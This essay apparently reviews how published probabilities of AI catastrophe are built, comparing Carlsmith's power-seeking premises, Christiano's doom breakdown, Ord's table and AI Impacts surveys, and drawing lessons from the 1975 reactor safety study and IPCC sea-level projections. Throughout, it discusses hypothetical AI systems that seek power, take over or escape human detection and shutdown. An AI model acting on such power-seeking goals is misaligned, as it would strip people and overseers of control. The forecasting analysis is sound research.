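A dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* provides a good test. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and arrived at a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, causes extinction or permanently takes power from humans. He multiplied five chances of things going wrong:

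- People build superintelligent AI: 90%.
- Ordinary training fails to give it acceptable goals: 30%.
- More sophisticated methods fail too: 30%.
- People don't shut it down after a near miss: 40%.
- It is able to defeat humanity: 80%.

The blogger knew about the fallacy and said that he had assumed the failure of the earlier safeguards each time. Harms replied that saying so is not enough. Take the second and third steps, each of which the blogger gave a 70% chance of success. If ordinary training has failed, giving AI acceptable goals is probably harder than we thought, so we should be less confident in the sophisticated methods. If the chance for the sophisticated methods should be 40%, the result doubles from 2.6% to 5.2%. Harms may still find this too low, but correcting for one overlooked connection leaves the estimate far from near-certainty.

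Yudkowsky's criticism is harder to apply to Carlsmith. He gave his last premise 95%, so he was willing to use high numbers. He also wrote that the probability of premise 4 "goes up a lot" once we assume premises 2 and 3, which is the kind of updating Yudkowsky asked for. Premise 5 is more open to criticism. If people have let AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage, they have already missed many warnings, so one could argue that his 40% is too low. Raising it to 80% would double his total to about 10%.

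He also checked whether the number of premises mattered. The three-premise version gave him about 5% again, and so did a version in which he estimated how likely things were to go well. This is weak evidence, because he had got used to thinking in six premises and had deliberately made the versions agree.

Other people's answers are better evidence that using six premises doesn't guarantee a low result. Lifland's values for the same six multiply to 30%, while the philosopher David Thorstad's multiply to about 0.00002%. Their results differ by a factor of more than a million, mainly because Thorstad gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and premise 5 a probability of 0.5%. Soares, too, thought the gap between 5% and 77% came mostly from disagreement about AI. He expected advanced AI sooner than Carlsmith did, and thought one system with a deep enough understanding of science could defeat everyone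 else.

Multiplying the probabilities of steps is therefore most trustworthy when there are few steps, each is necessary, and the estimator considers what they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened. It also helps to estimate the overall probability directly and look for the cause of any large gap between the two results. Failing to do these things usually makes an estimate of takeover too low. Critics who say that a clear causal story inflates such an estimate would have to show that this effect is larger than the downward bias.

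### Whether slow harm would be permanent

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, and it is easy to explain why a takeover would be. Carlsmith contrasts takeover with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't counteract the cleanup. An AI system seeking to keep power would work against anyone trying to regain it, perhaps with more skill than they have.

He also accounts for people fighting back. He expects early failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and he points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. Partly because of these possible responses, he gave premise 4 only 65% and premise 5 only 40%. The superforecasters presumably gave such responses even more weight.

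Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that accounts of slow catastrophe lack this element. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he examines Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario and Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. Both, he says, rely only on feedback that makes the danger worse and give little attention to feedback that would slow the process, so people in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

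Past resistance to new technology makes this hard to believe. English textile workers revolted against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, writers and other creative workers have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand limits on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He expects people whose jobs and fortunes depend on AI to form an opposing bloc, and he thinks conflict between the two groups could change the course of events.

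*Why do we need social singularity?* also stresses that people respond to what they expect. A financially sound bank can fail because its customers believe that it will. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to escape human control could lead people to restrict it before it does. Jedlička calls such a social upheaval a "social singularity". Predicting disempowerment might therefore help to prevent it.

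His most damaging point may be that countries differ. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of human influence. But the European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, and the United States has largely relied on voluntary measures. For the loss to be global, all these systems would have to fail, despite their different laws and interests.

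### How the critics could reply

Kulveit and colleagues have a good reply, which is that resistance works only while employers and governments still need people. Once that need ends, people can be as angry as the machine-breakers were but have less power to act. Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to hold off a revolution, but thinks they treat the possibility of conflict only in passing. He also accepts that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived.

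The dispute is about how quickly people lose the ability to correct course. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose resistance has a 30% chance each decade of reversing people's loss of power. The chance that the loss continues for five decades is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Now suppose the chance of a reversal shrinks as people lose economic and political power, from 30% in the first decade to 20%, 10%, 5% and 2% in the next four. The chance that the loss continues throughout rises to about 47%. Jedlička's argument therefore depends on people keeping enough power to resist in later decades, while Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on people losing that power before most of them see the danger.

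They can answer the point about different countries by appealing to competition. If a country that keeps humans in charge becomes poorer or weaker than its rivals, it will be under pressure to copy them. This argument has some force in military matters, where falling behind can be fatal, but less for culture or welfare policy, since countries have kept very different welfare systems for decades while trading and competing with each other.

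Kasirzadeh can reply that conflict doesn't always correct a society's course, and that in her thought experiment it helps cause the collapse. Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the people in power, perhaps permanently, and that past societies' luck in escaping technological traps doesn't guarantee that future ones will escape. But Kasirzadeh doesn't explain why the collapse would be permanent, and his examples of resistance make that omission more noticeable.

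Some of Jedlička's criticism applies equally to takeover. He says that gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold exactly as described, but that is true of any detailed story about the future, and Carlsmith had the same worry about his own. Public resistance could also prevent a takeover by stopping companies from building the systems it requires. Jedlička doesn't estimate how much resistance lowers the probability of either outcome. His critique gives someone who had ignored resistance a good reason to lower their estimate of gradual disempowerment, but it doesn't show that this estimate should be lower than the one for takeover.

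### What the defence leaves unanswered

The argument from multiplication supports only estimates that were made by multiplying probabilities, as Carlsmith's was. It doesn't show whether a vivid story of takeover has raised a number that someone gave in an interview. The inflation claim could therefore be true of most figures in the news even if it is false of Carlsmith's.

The defence also does not rebut the omission claim. The superforecasters' 1% is the probability that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, so it would be the same whether gradual disempowerment were certain or impossible. Even if takeover is more likely than all the diffuse risks combined, a reader still needs estimates of both to know the total risk.

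Harms made a similar complaint about the 2.6% estimate. Its five stages leave little room for scenarios in which people gradually lose power or give up parts of their humanity to keep up with AI. They also leave out misuse, which the blogger separately put at 8%, about three times his figure for misaligned AI. Quoting only the 2.6% therefore omits the danger he thought was greater.

Lifland put catastrophe through Carlsmith's six premises at 30%, and existential catastrophe involving AI by any route at roughly 35% to 40%, so the first estimate leaves out between a seventh and a quarter of the total risk. He didn't say how much of that difference came from diffuse risks, and some of it may come from misuse or from takeovers in which one of the premises is false.

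## The case against comparing such probabilities at all

Some people reject the idea that these probabilities are worth comparing, which both critics and defenders of the published estimates assume. If one forecaster puts takeover at 5% and another puts gradual disempowerment at 50%, they would say that both figures are too poorly supported to show which danger is greater. Critics want the estimates to cover diffuse risks, and defenders think takeover deserves the larger share, but in their view including diffuse risks would only add more poorly supported figures to the total.

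### What could justify a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to using such estimates in public policy, but not to forecasting as research or as a help to private companies. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom. If it stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to use, many people would be worse off now, and the government could not justify that to them by citing a forecaster's estimate of a 10% risk.

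A forecaster could defend a number by pointing to past cases, a tested theory or a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk from AI have none of these.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the past accidents of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the group always takes judgment, but a different choice might change the insurer's estimate by only 20%. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

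A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear weapons tests to help calculate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin world agriculture. AI forecasters have no equivalent. Some assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

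Without past cases or a theory, forecasters rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Policymakers also interpret the same figure differently. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her own estimate was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower.

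### What a forecasting record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that when forecasters can't explain their numbers, a good track record isn't enough reason to trust their estimates for rare events. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. To be 95% sure that the first gets the better score, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

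These numbers are so large because the 1% floor matters for only one question in a hundred, and makes little difference even there. Averaged over all questions, it changes the score by about one part in 10,000, while luck makes individual scores vary by about 0.3. The effect of luck on the average shrinks slowly, with the square root of the number of questions.

But the calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out. Take 1,000 questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and 1%. About five of the events should happen, but the second forecaster's answers imply at least ten, and the scores would usually reflect that difference. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call such overestimation undetectable. It would still take millions of questions to distinguish a forecaster who is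 right about one-in-a-million risks from one whose estimates are ten times too high.

Their other doubt about track records is harder to answer. A good record on ordinary questions may be little evidence that someone can predict extinction, just as a good record on elections wouldn't make us believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, gives the forecasters' side in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. The example is a question Metaculus opened in December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The group forecast rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. The result is impressive, but Hickman chose this one question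 after the outcome was known, and events settled it within eleven weeks.

Her better argument is that if the pace of AI progress keeps surprising someone, we have less reason to believe them when they dismiss AI as hype. A good record of predicting AI progress supports the early steps of a long-range forecast, such as Carlsmith's premise about when people could build dangerously capable systems. It offers much less support for the later steps, where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most, because it is hard to think of a short-range question that would test anyone's judgment about a permanent loss of human power.

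### How careful reasoners could disagree without error

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even perfect reasoners with unlimited computing power could give very different probabilities of AI catastrophe. The essay calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives roughly the same value on the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical in this sense. The essay argues that the probability of AI catastrophe is not, for one reason to do with evidence and another to do with what counts as the event.

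The argument about evidence uses Bayes' rule, under which a person multiplies their odds of catastrophe by how many times likelier the new evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose one person starts with a 50% probability of catastrophe and another with 1%. Evidence that is ten times likelier if catastrophe is coming moves them to 91% and 9%, and they come close to agreeing only when it is about a thousand times likelier (99.9% and 91%). Evidence that is equally likely either way changes neither estimate. According to the essay, hypotheses of doom and of safety both predict the uneventful years before a catastrophe, so those years can't bring the two estimates closer.

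People can also disagree about what a piece of evidence means. If a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software, one person may raise their estimate of the risk because they conclude that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it. Another may lower theirs because they expect the scare to make governments act in time. More news of this kind would move their estimates further apart.

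This argument is too strong. According to the essay, a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter. But someone who gives a 90% chance that superintelligent AI takes over within 20 years of its arrival has made a prediction that can be tested. If those 20 years pass peacefully, the evidence favours the view of an optimist who was sure of safety over theirs by ten to one. Experiments on whether training gives AI systems unintended goals can also change people's minds about particular premises. The real worry is that decisive evidence may come too late to be useful.

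The argument about the event itself is more convincing. Suppose a computer simulates thousands of futures, and a program must mark each one in which humanity permanently loses its potential. The program has to stop at some point, and humanity might recover a year later, so every workable program will mislabel some futures. Two people who choose different stopping rules are estimating the chances of different sets of futures, so both can calculate correctly and get different answers.

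Forecasts of diffuse risks are much harder to settle than forecasts of extinction. Extinction is certain once the last person dies, but if people live on comfortably without influence, there is no comparable point at which the outcome is settled. Estimators may therefore have a good reason to leave such futures out.

### Why forecasters still want a number

Refusing to give a probability does not free anyone from acting on one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. On those figures alone, it is worth having if the catastrophe has more than a 0.1% chance of happening. A minister who rejects the rule only because it costs too much is acting as if the chance were lower, whether or not she has ever written a number down. (She might have other reasons, such as doubting that the rule would work.)

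Hickman makes this point against Narayanan and Kapoor. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they want policies that suit a range of possible estimates. She asks how large the increase would be and what the range is. Aryeh Englander, commenting on AI Snake Oil, where the essay appeared, added that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't make the risk any smaller.

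A written number also lets other people find mistakes, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts AI existential risk at one in a million. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the existential risk estimate to one in a thousand if that attack happened. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman doesn't mention the contradiction, and nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

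None of this justifies assigning a high probability to AI catastrophe, since someone who has to give a figure can give a tiny one. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to people who assign a sizeable probability to an implausible claim, offer no substantial new evidence for it, and then argue from the enormous stakes.

*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) raises a further problem with ranking uncertain estimates, called the optimiser's curse: random errors tend to push the most uncertain items to the top of the list. Suppose five risks each have a true probability of 1%, and an estimator is equally likely to put each one ten times too high or ten times too low. There is a 97% chance that she puts at least one at 10%, above a sixth risk that really is 5% and that she estimates correctly. If diffuse risks are harder to estimate than takeover,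 publishing numbers for both could make diffuse risks look too important, the reverse of what critics complain about today.

### The reactor study that left out too much

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. No American commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and can release large amounts of radioactivity, so they couldn't estimate the probability by counting past cases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) instead estimated it by tracing thousands of accident sequences through a plant's safety systems, using data on how often pumps and valves fail and operators make mistakes.

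The team estimated a one-in-20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, they put the chance of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, about the same as for a meteor strike on an American population centre. They admitted they couldn't prove their list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely they had missed one that would significantly change the risk.

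Critics disagreed, including the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). The campaign group later complained that plant risk studies assume far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience shows. The Commission also appointed a review group that included both critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the review group doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed. It also thought the study dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards together.

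A single common cause of failure can outweigh everything else in such a calculation. If an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of an accident is one in a million. Including a one-in-10,000 chance of a fire that disables all three makes the accident about a hundred times as likely, even though none of the original figures was wrong.

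The study's analysis of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant showed another weakness. The last four pressure relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because the compressed air that powered them had run out. The analysts treated this as a random event and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same method would give a car that goes 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

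The study also left out things that made reactors safer. For example, its main analysis gave little credit for improvisation by staff, which saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. Lewis and colleagues therefore couldn't say whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated margin of error, a factor of five in either direction, was too narrow.

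Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* was more favourable. It concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, but it too found the error bars far too narrow. In 1979 the reactor at Three Mile Island melted down. If American plants had run for a combined 500 reactor-years by then, the study's figure implied about a 2.5% chance of at least one core melt. One accident can't prove that the figure was too low, but it should make us less confident in it.

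Lewis and colleagues said that where there is too little data, analysts should still map the accident sequences and state the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable". A bound limits how large a risk could be without estimating its actual size. Lewis and colleagues also criticised the executive summary, the part most people read, for not emphasising the uncertainties enough. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted a successor study in 1989, it asked for a peer review because the study's credibility mattered so much.

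Critics of the 1975 reactor study still valued its method. The study had found that a problem with a check valve was the main contributor to core-melt risk in one type of reactor, and by 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it. An estimate can help people choose what to fix even if its figure for total risk is unreliable.

### The ice that sea-level projections left out

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), projected that seas would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres between the late twentieth century and the 2090s, depending on emissions. The panel assumed that glaciers would keep the extra speed they had recently gained. It left out any further acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, a process climate scientists knew about but couldn't model.

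Jonathan Gregory, one of the report's scientists, told Scienceline (2007) that some colleagues suspected the recent thinning was temporary and not necessarily due to global warming. If so, the projected rise would be 0.02 metres smaller. If ice loss instead grew in step with warming, the top of the range would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher. The IPCC published both adjustments as illustrations and declined to say which was more likely.

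The IPCC stated in the heading of its summary table that the range excluded rapid changes in ice flow, but many readers missed it. RealClimate (2007) describes newspaper articles claiming that the IPCC had lowered its sea-level projection from 88 centimetres to 59. The IPCC explained that the earlier report would have had a similar range if it had treated uncertainty in the same way. This supports one step of the omission claim, that people mistake a partial figure for the whole, and shows that a warning in a table heading may not prevent the mistake.

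GRID-Arendal's chart *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* does better, showing the modelled range as a dark bar and extending it with a lighter bar for the poorly understood behaviour of ice. Its caption quotes the IPCC's warning that "larger values cannot be excluded". Later IPCC reports gave a separate low-confidence range for ice-sheet processes that scientists still could not model well.

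### Publishing a number with its exclusions

These cases suggest a middle course between trusting a single figure and refusing to give one. An estimator can publish the number, name what it excludes in the same sentence, and give bounds or a scenario for the excluded risks. Carlsmith's estimate might then read, "The probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, excluding misuse and any gradual loss of human influence in which no AI system seeks power, is above 10%." A description of gradual disempowerment could follow without a probability. Carlsmith already says most of this in a footnote, but a journalist who quoted this sentence in full would also quote the exclusions.

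Publishing a wider range of probabilities would not inform readers about dangers outside the model. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%, but prefers to show the whole spread of results because some of his inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. That spread shows only how unsure he is about the danger he modelled. Similarly, a wider range for melting ice would not have covered faster ice flow unless someone had included it.

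Bounds are much harder to find for AI risk than for reactor accidents or sea-level rise. Years of operation without a core melt limited how dangerous reactors could plausibly be, and physics limits how fast ice can reach the sea. Nothing comparable limits the probability of gradual disempowerment. If takeover has a 5% chance and all other routes together have anywhere from 0% to 90%, the total lies between 5% and 95%. That range reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to be useful. Engineers also had failure records for pumps and valves, whereas the most dangerous AI systems don't exist yet. People also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe, while a metre of sea-level rise has an agreed meaning.

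Climate scientists can also state their projections separately for each possible emissions path. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable just to sell them. A forecast of AI risk therefore includes an unstated forecast of how much safety work people will do. For these reasons, a scenario is often the most an estimator can honestly offer for diffuse risks.

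It may be possible to forecast early signs instead. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* suggests that people with different estimates should agree in advance on an observable warning sign, and on whether it should raise or lower those estimates. Hickman thinks much of the value of forecasting lies in finding such signs, and Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of changes in the labour market and military spending on AI. This could suit diffuse risks well. For example, people could forecast whether labour's share of US economic output, now about 60%, will fall below 40% by 2040. They would still have to agree on what a fall meant, since someone who expects people to live well and keep their influence as shareholders might not worry about it.

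## What the best-known figures count

Whether a headline figure includes diffuse risk depends on what the estimator counted as a catastrophe, the date by which it had to happen, and whether a slow loss of human influence would qualify. It can also depend on whether the estimator added an "other" category for dangers not listed by name. Estimators may exclude diffuse risk, combine it with takeover in a single figure, or give it a separate figure.

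### Figures that leave slow loss out

Carlsmith's estimate is the simplest case, since all his premises concern AI systems that seek power. (Structural causes such as competition between companies can still be part of a takeover figure like his.)

When Carlsmith shared a draft of his report, one reader asked him to add his estimates of existential risk from AI in general and from all sources combined. The reader was worried about how much an estimate depends on how its author defines the category. A narrow definition of "misaligned AI" leaves some dangers in a wider category that has no estimate. This lowers the estimate without making the world safer, and people who see only the smaller number may feel reassured.

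Suppose a forecaster gives takeover a 5% chance, catastrophic misuse 4% and gradual disempowerment 3%, and thinks that at most one of them can happen. She could honestly publish 5%, 9% or 12% as her estimate of "AI risk", depending on whether she counts takeover alone, takeover and misuse, or all three.

The reader also pointed out that some people are more optimistic than others about everything, which makes their numbers hard to compare. If one person puts the risk of takeover at 2% and the total risk at 4%, and another puts them at 20% and 40%, they disagree tenfold about the size of the danger but agree that takeover accounts for half of it. Nobody can see this agreement if both publish only the takeover figure.

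Evan Hubinger's figure from September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also reports, covers human extinction within a decade. He didn't restrict the cause, so a slow process would count if it killed everyone by 2036. But gradual disempowerment is unlikely to kill everyone that quickly, and the figure excludes futures in which people survive without influence.

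Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar figure on the BBC's Newsnight that month. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he thought a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not unreasonable. He mentioned engineered viruses, cyberattacks and AI that causes chaos just by talking to people, along with "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to". The words "if it wanted to" suggest he was thinking of an AI with its own goals.

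Hubinger and Hinton ask about extinction within ten years, which leaves out most diffuse risk. The omission doesn't necessarily mean they judged that risk to be small.

Estimates of extinction with no deadline are harder to interpret. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about half. Andrew Critch, whose 50% estimate came up earlier, expects people to cede control gradually and then die out. Someone who expects that outcome and someone who expects a sudden attack could both give a figure like Irving's.

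### Questions broad enough to include it

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it assigned each respondent at random to one of three wordings of the extinction question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers:

- **General wording:** the question described earlier, about future AI advances causing extinction or equally severe and permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.
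- **Control wording:** the chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes this outcome. The median was 10% and the mean 19.4%, from 661 people.
- **100-year wording:** the chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years. The median was 5% and the mean 14.4%, from 655 people.

Gradual disempowerment would count under the general and 100-year wordings if it became severe and permanent. The control wording is narrower. If every AI system obeys its owner while people as a whole lose influence, most respondents probably wouldn't call this an inability to control AI. One could argue that they should, because nobody could stop the process, but that isn't the obvious reading of the wording.

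Any catastrophe that fits the control wording also fits the general one, so the general estimate should be at least as high. Its median is instead five percentage points lower, so diffuse risk can't be estimated by subtracting the control figure from the general one. The difference between the means is 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% for the general wording and 10% for the control wording. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely, which is some support for the inflation claim.

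We can't tell from the wording what respondents were picturing. The 2023 survey also asked them how likely it was that at least some advanced AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. They rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. Some of them may therefore have been thinking of other routes to disaster. But a researcher can think power-seeking is unlikely and still give a 5% chance to a catastrophe that depends on it.

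According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tests its questions by asking people to think aloud while taking the survey. It could more easily learn what respondents have in mind by asking some of these people to describe the catastrophe they imagine as they choose a number.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the median for the general wording doubled to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so the combined median had only just reached that level. The article also notes that the question covers a permanent loss of human power as well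 as extinction.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are more explicit about what they count. In *AI Survival Stories*, they estimate the risk that humanity doesn't survive AI over the next few thousand years. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. They don't count a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but leave people much freedom in their personal lives.

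This definition includes only part of gradual disempowerment. Under it, a comfortable population with no say in politics has survived. It also excludes some takeovers, such as one in which a hostile AI system seized every government but otherwise left people alone.

Cappelen and his co-writers start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if one of the premises is false, which could happen in four ways:

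1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research.
3. The goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying us.
4. People reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways it could survive fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. With a 90% chance each, the risk falls to one in 10,000, and with a 10% chance each, it rises to about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the most optimistic version unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, for example at least 5%.

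An estimator who multiplies probabilities of failure in this way doesn't need a complete list of disasters. Cappelen and colleagues say in a footnote that they won't compare the ways AI might destroy humanity, among which they include "gradual economic disempowerment". They allow for a catch-all category of other ways to survive, but adding it would lower the estimated risk.

The last two safeguards could still lead an estimator to overlook a slow loss of autonomy, because both suggest an AI system that wants to harm us. In the 50% example, there is an 18.75% chance that AI becomes extremely powerful but its goals or human oversight save us. If competition between companies and states still gradually takes away people's autonomy in a fifth of those cases, then strictly the safeguards have failed there, because humanity hasn't survived in the required sense. An estimator who forgot these cases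 would report a risk of 6.25% instead of 10%.

Some well-known estimates don't define the catastrophe they refer to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio as giving a 20% probability in 2023 that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also quotes Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Amodei's more recent estimate, a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", is no more precise. These estimates belong with those that include diffuse risk only because neither man rules out a slow catastrophe in these remarks.

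One person's estimate can vary greatly depending on how the risk is defined. In a 2023 forum discussion, *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, Matthew Barnett gave a single-digit probability that AI suddenly takes over the world and quickly kills everyone. He said his figure for human extinction or disempowerment from any cause was higher, especially over very long periods. He could have given either figure as his "p(doom)".

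### Where Ord's "slow slide" belongs

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 6. His table gives 1 in 10 to "unaligned artificial intelligence", 1 in 50 to other risks from human activity and 1 in 30 to unforeseen ones. The last two are catch-all categories, but neither is specific to AI.

Ord wrote that he had focused on an AI system seizing control because he found it the most plausible existential risk from AI. He named two other threats, deliberate misuse and "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which people hand a growing share of power to AI systems. The slow slide is close to gradual disempowerment, and Ord discusses it as an existential risk. This suggests that he doesn't apply his "single decisive event" requirement as strictly as Kasirzadeh's criticism assumes.

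It isn't clear where Toby Ord's table of existential risks counts a gradual AI catastrophe. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* considers three possibilities: his 1 in 10 estimate for AI covers every kind of AI catastrophe, it covers some kinds and the rest are negligible, or it covers some kinds and he didn't directly estimate the rest.

It is hard to believe that Ord left the slow slide out because he thought it too unlikely. His table includes a risk of one in a billion, and he presumably thought the slow slide was likelier than that. If he didn't estimate it, then the claim that published estimates omit dangers without a clear causal story is true of the most influential table in the field.

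Alternatively, Ord may have counted the slow slide under "other" risks, which include dystopian scenarios as well as nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. If so, he gave it at most a 1 in 50 chance, a fifth of his figure for unaligned AI. He can't have counted it under unforeseen risks, since he describes it in the same chapter.

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which puts the risk from unaligned AI anywhere from about 3% to 30%. Given that range, whether he included another percentage point or two for a slow slide makes little difference to how worried a reader should be about AI overall. It does matter for comparing the two dangers, but readers can't make that comparison from the table.

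### Estimates that give it a number

Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, has published the most useful breakdown. In April 2023, Christiano (2023), in *My views on “doom”*, separated dying from having a bad future, because he thought a bad future without extinction was quite likely. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces his estimates. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. That total has three parts:

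- AI takeover: 22%. Of this, 15 points are for AI systems that humans build and 7 for even smarter systems that those systems build.
- Most humans dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism: 9%.
- Ruining the future in some other way while technology changes very fast: 15%. His examples are driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments.

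Takeover therefore accounts for slightly less than half of the total. The 15% catch-all for other ways of ruining the future is the closest thing to a figure for diffuse risk, but it could also include a permanent dystopia that began with a coup, which has an identifiable culprit and date.

The 22% may also include some diffuse risk. Christiano defines takeover by its result, a world governed by AI systems that don't share our values or care much about helping us. He doesn't require them to seize power, and he describes humanity as having given up control of its destiny. People could end up in that world by willingly handing over power one department at a time. But the ten-year deadline excludes a decline that becomes irreversible only decades after AI can do all human work.

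Christiano's figures also show what an extinction estimate misses. He gave an 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover within the ten years, half of his 22% for any takeover. Asking only about deaths would therefore leave out roughly half of takeover risk and nearly all of the 15%. An extinction figure omits diffuse risk mainly because it counts only deaths, which also excludes takeovers that people survive.

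Christiano described these estimates as rough, saying that he might give 50% one day and 66% or 33% on another. He also said that only the 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build had much to do with his job, and that he had thought about the other questions in passing. He had therefore studied the questions about diffuse risk least.

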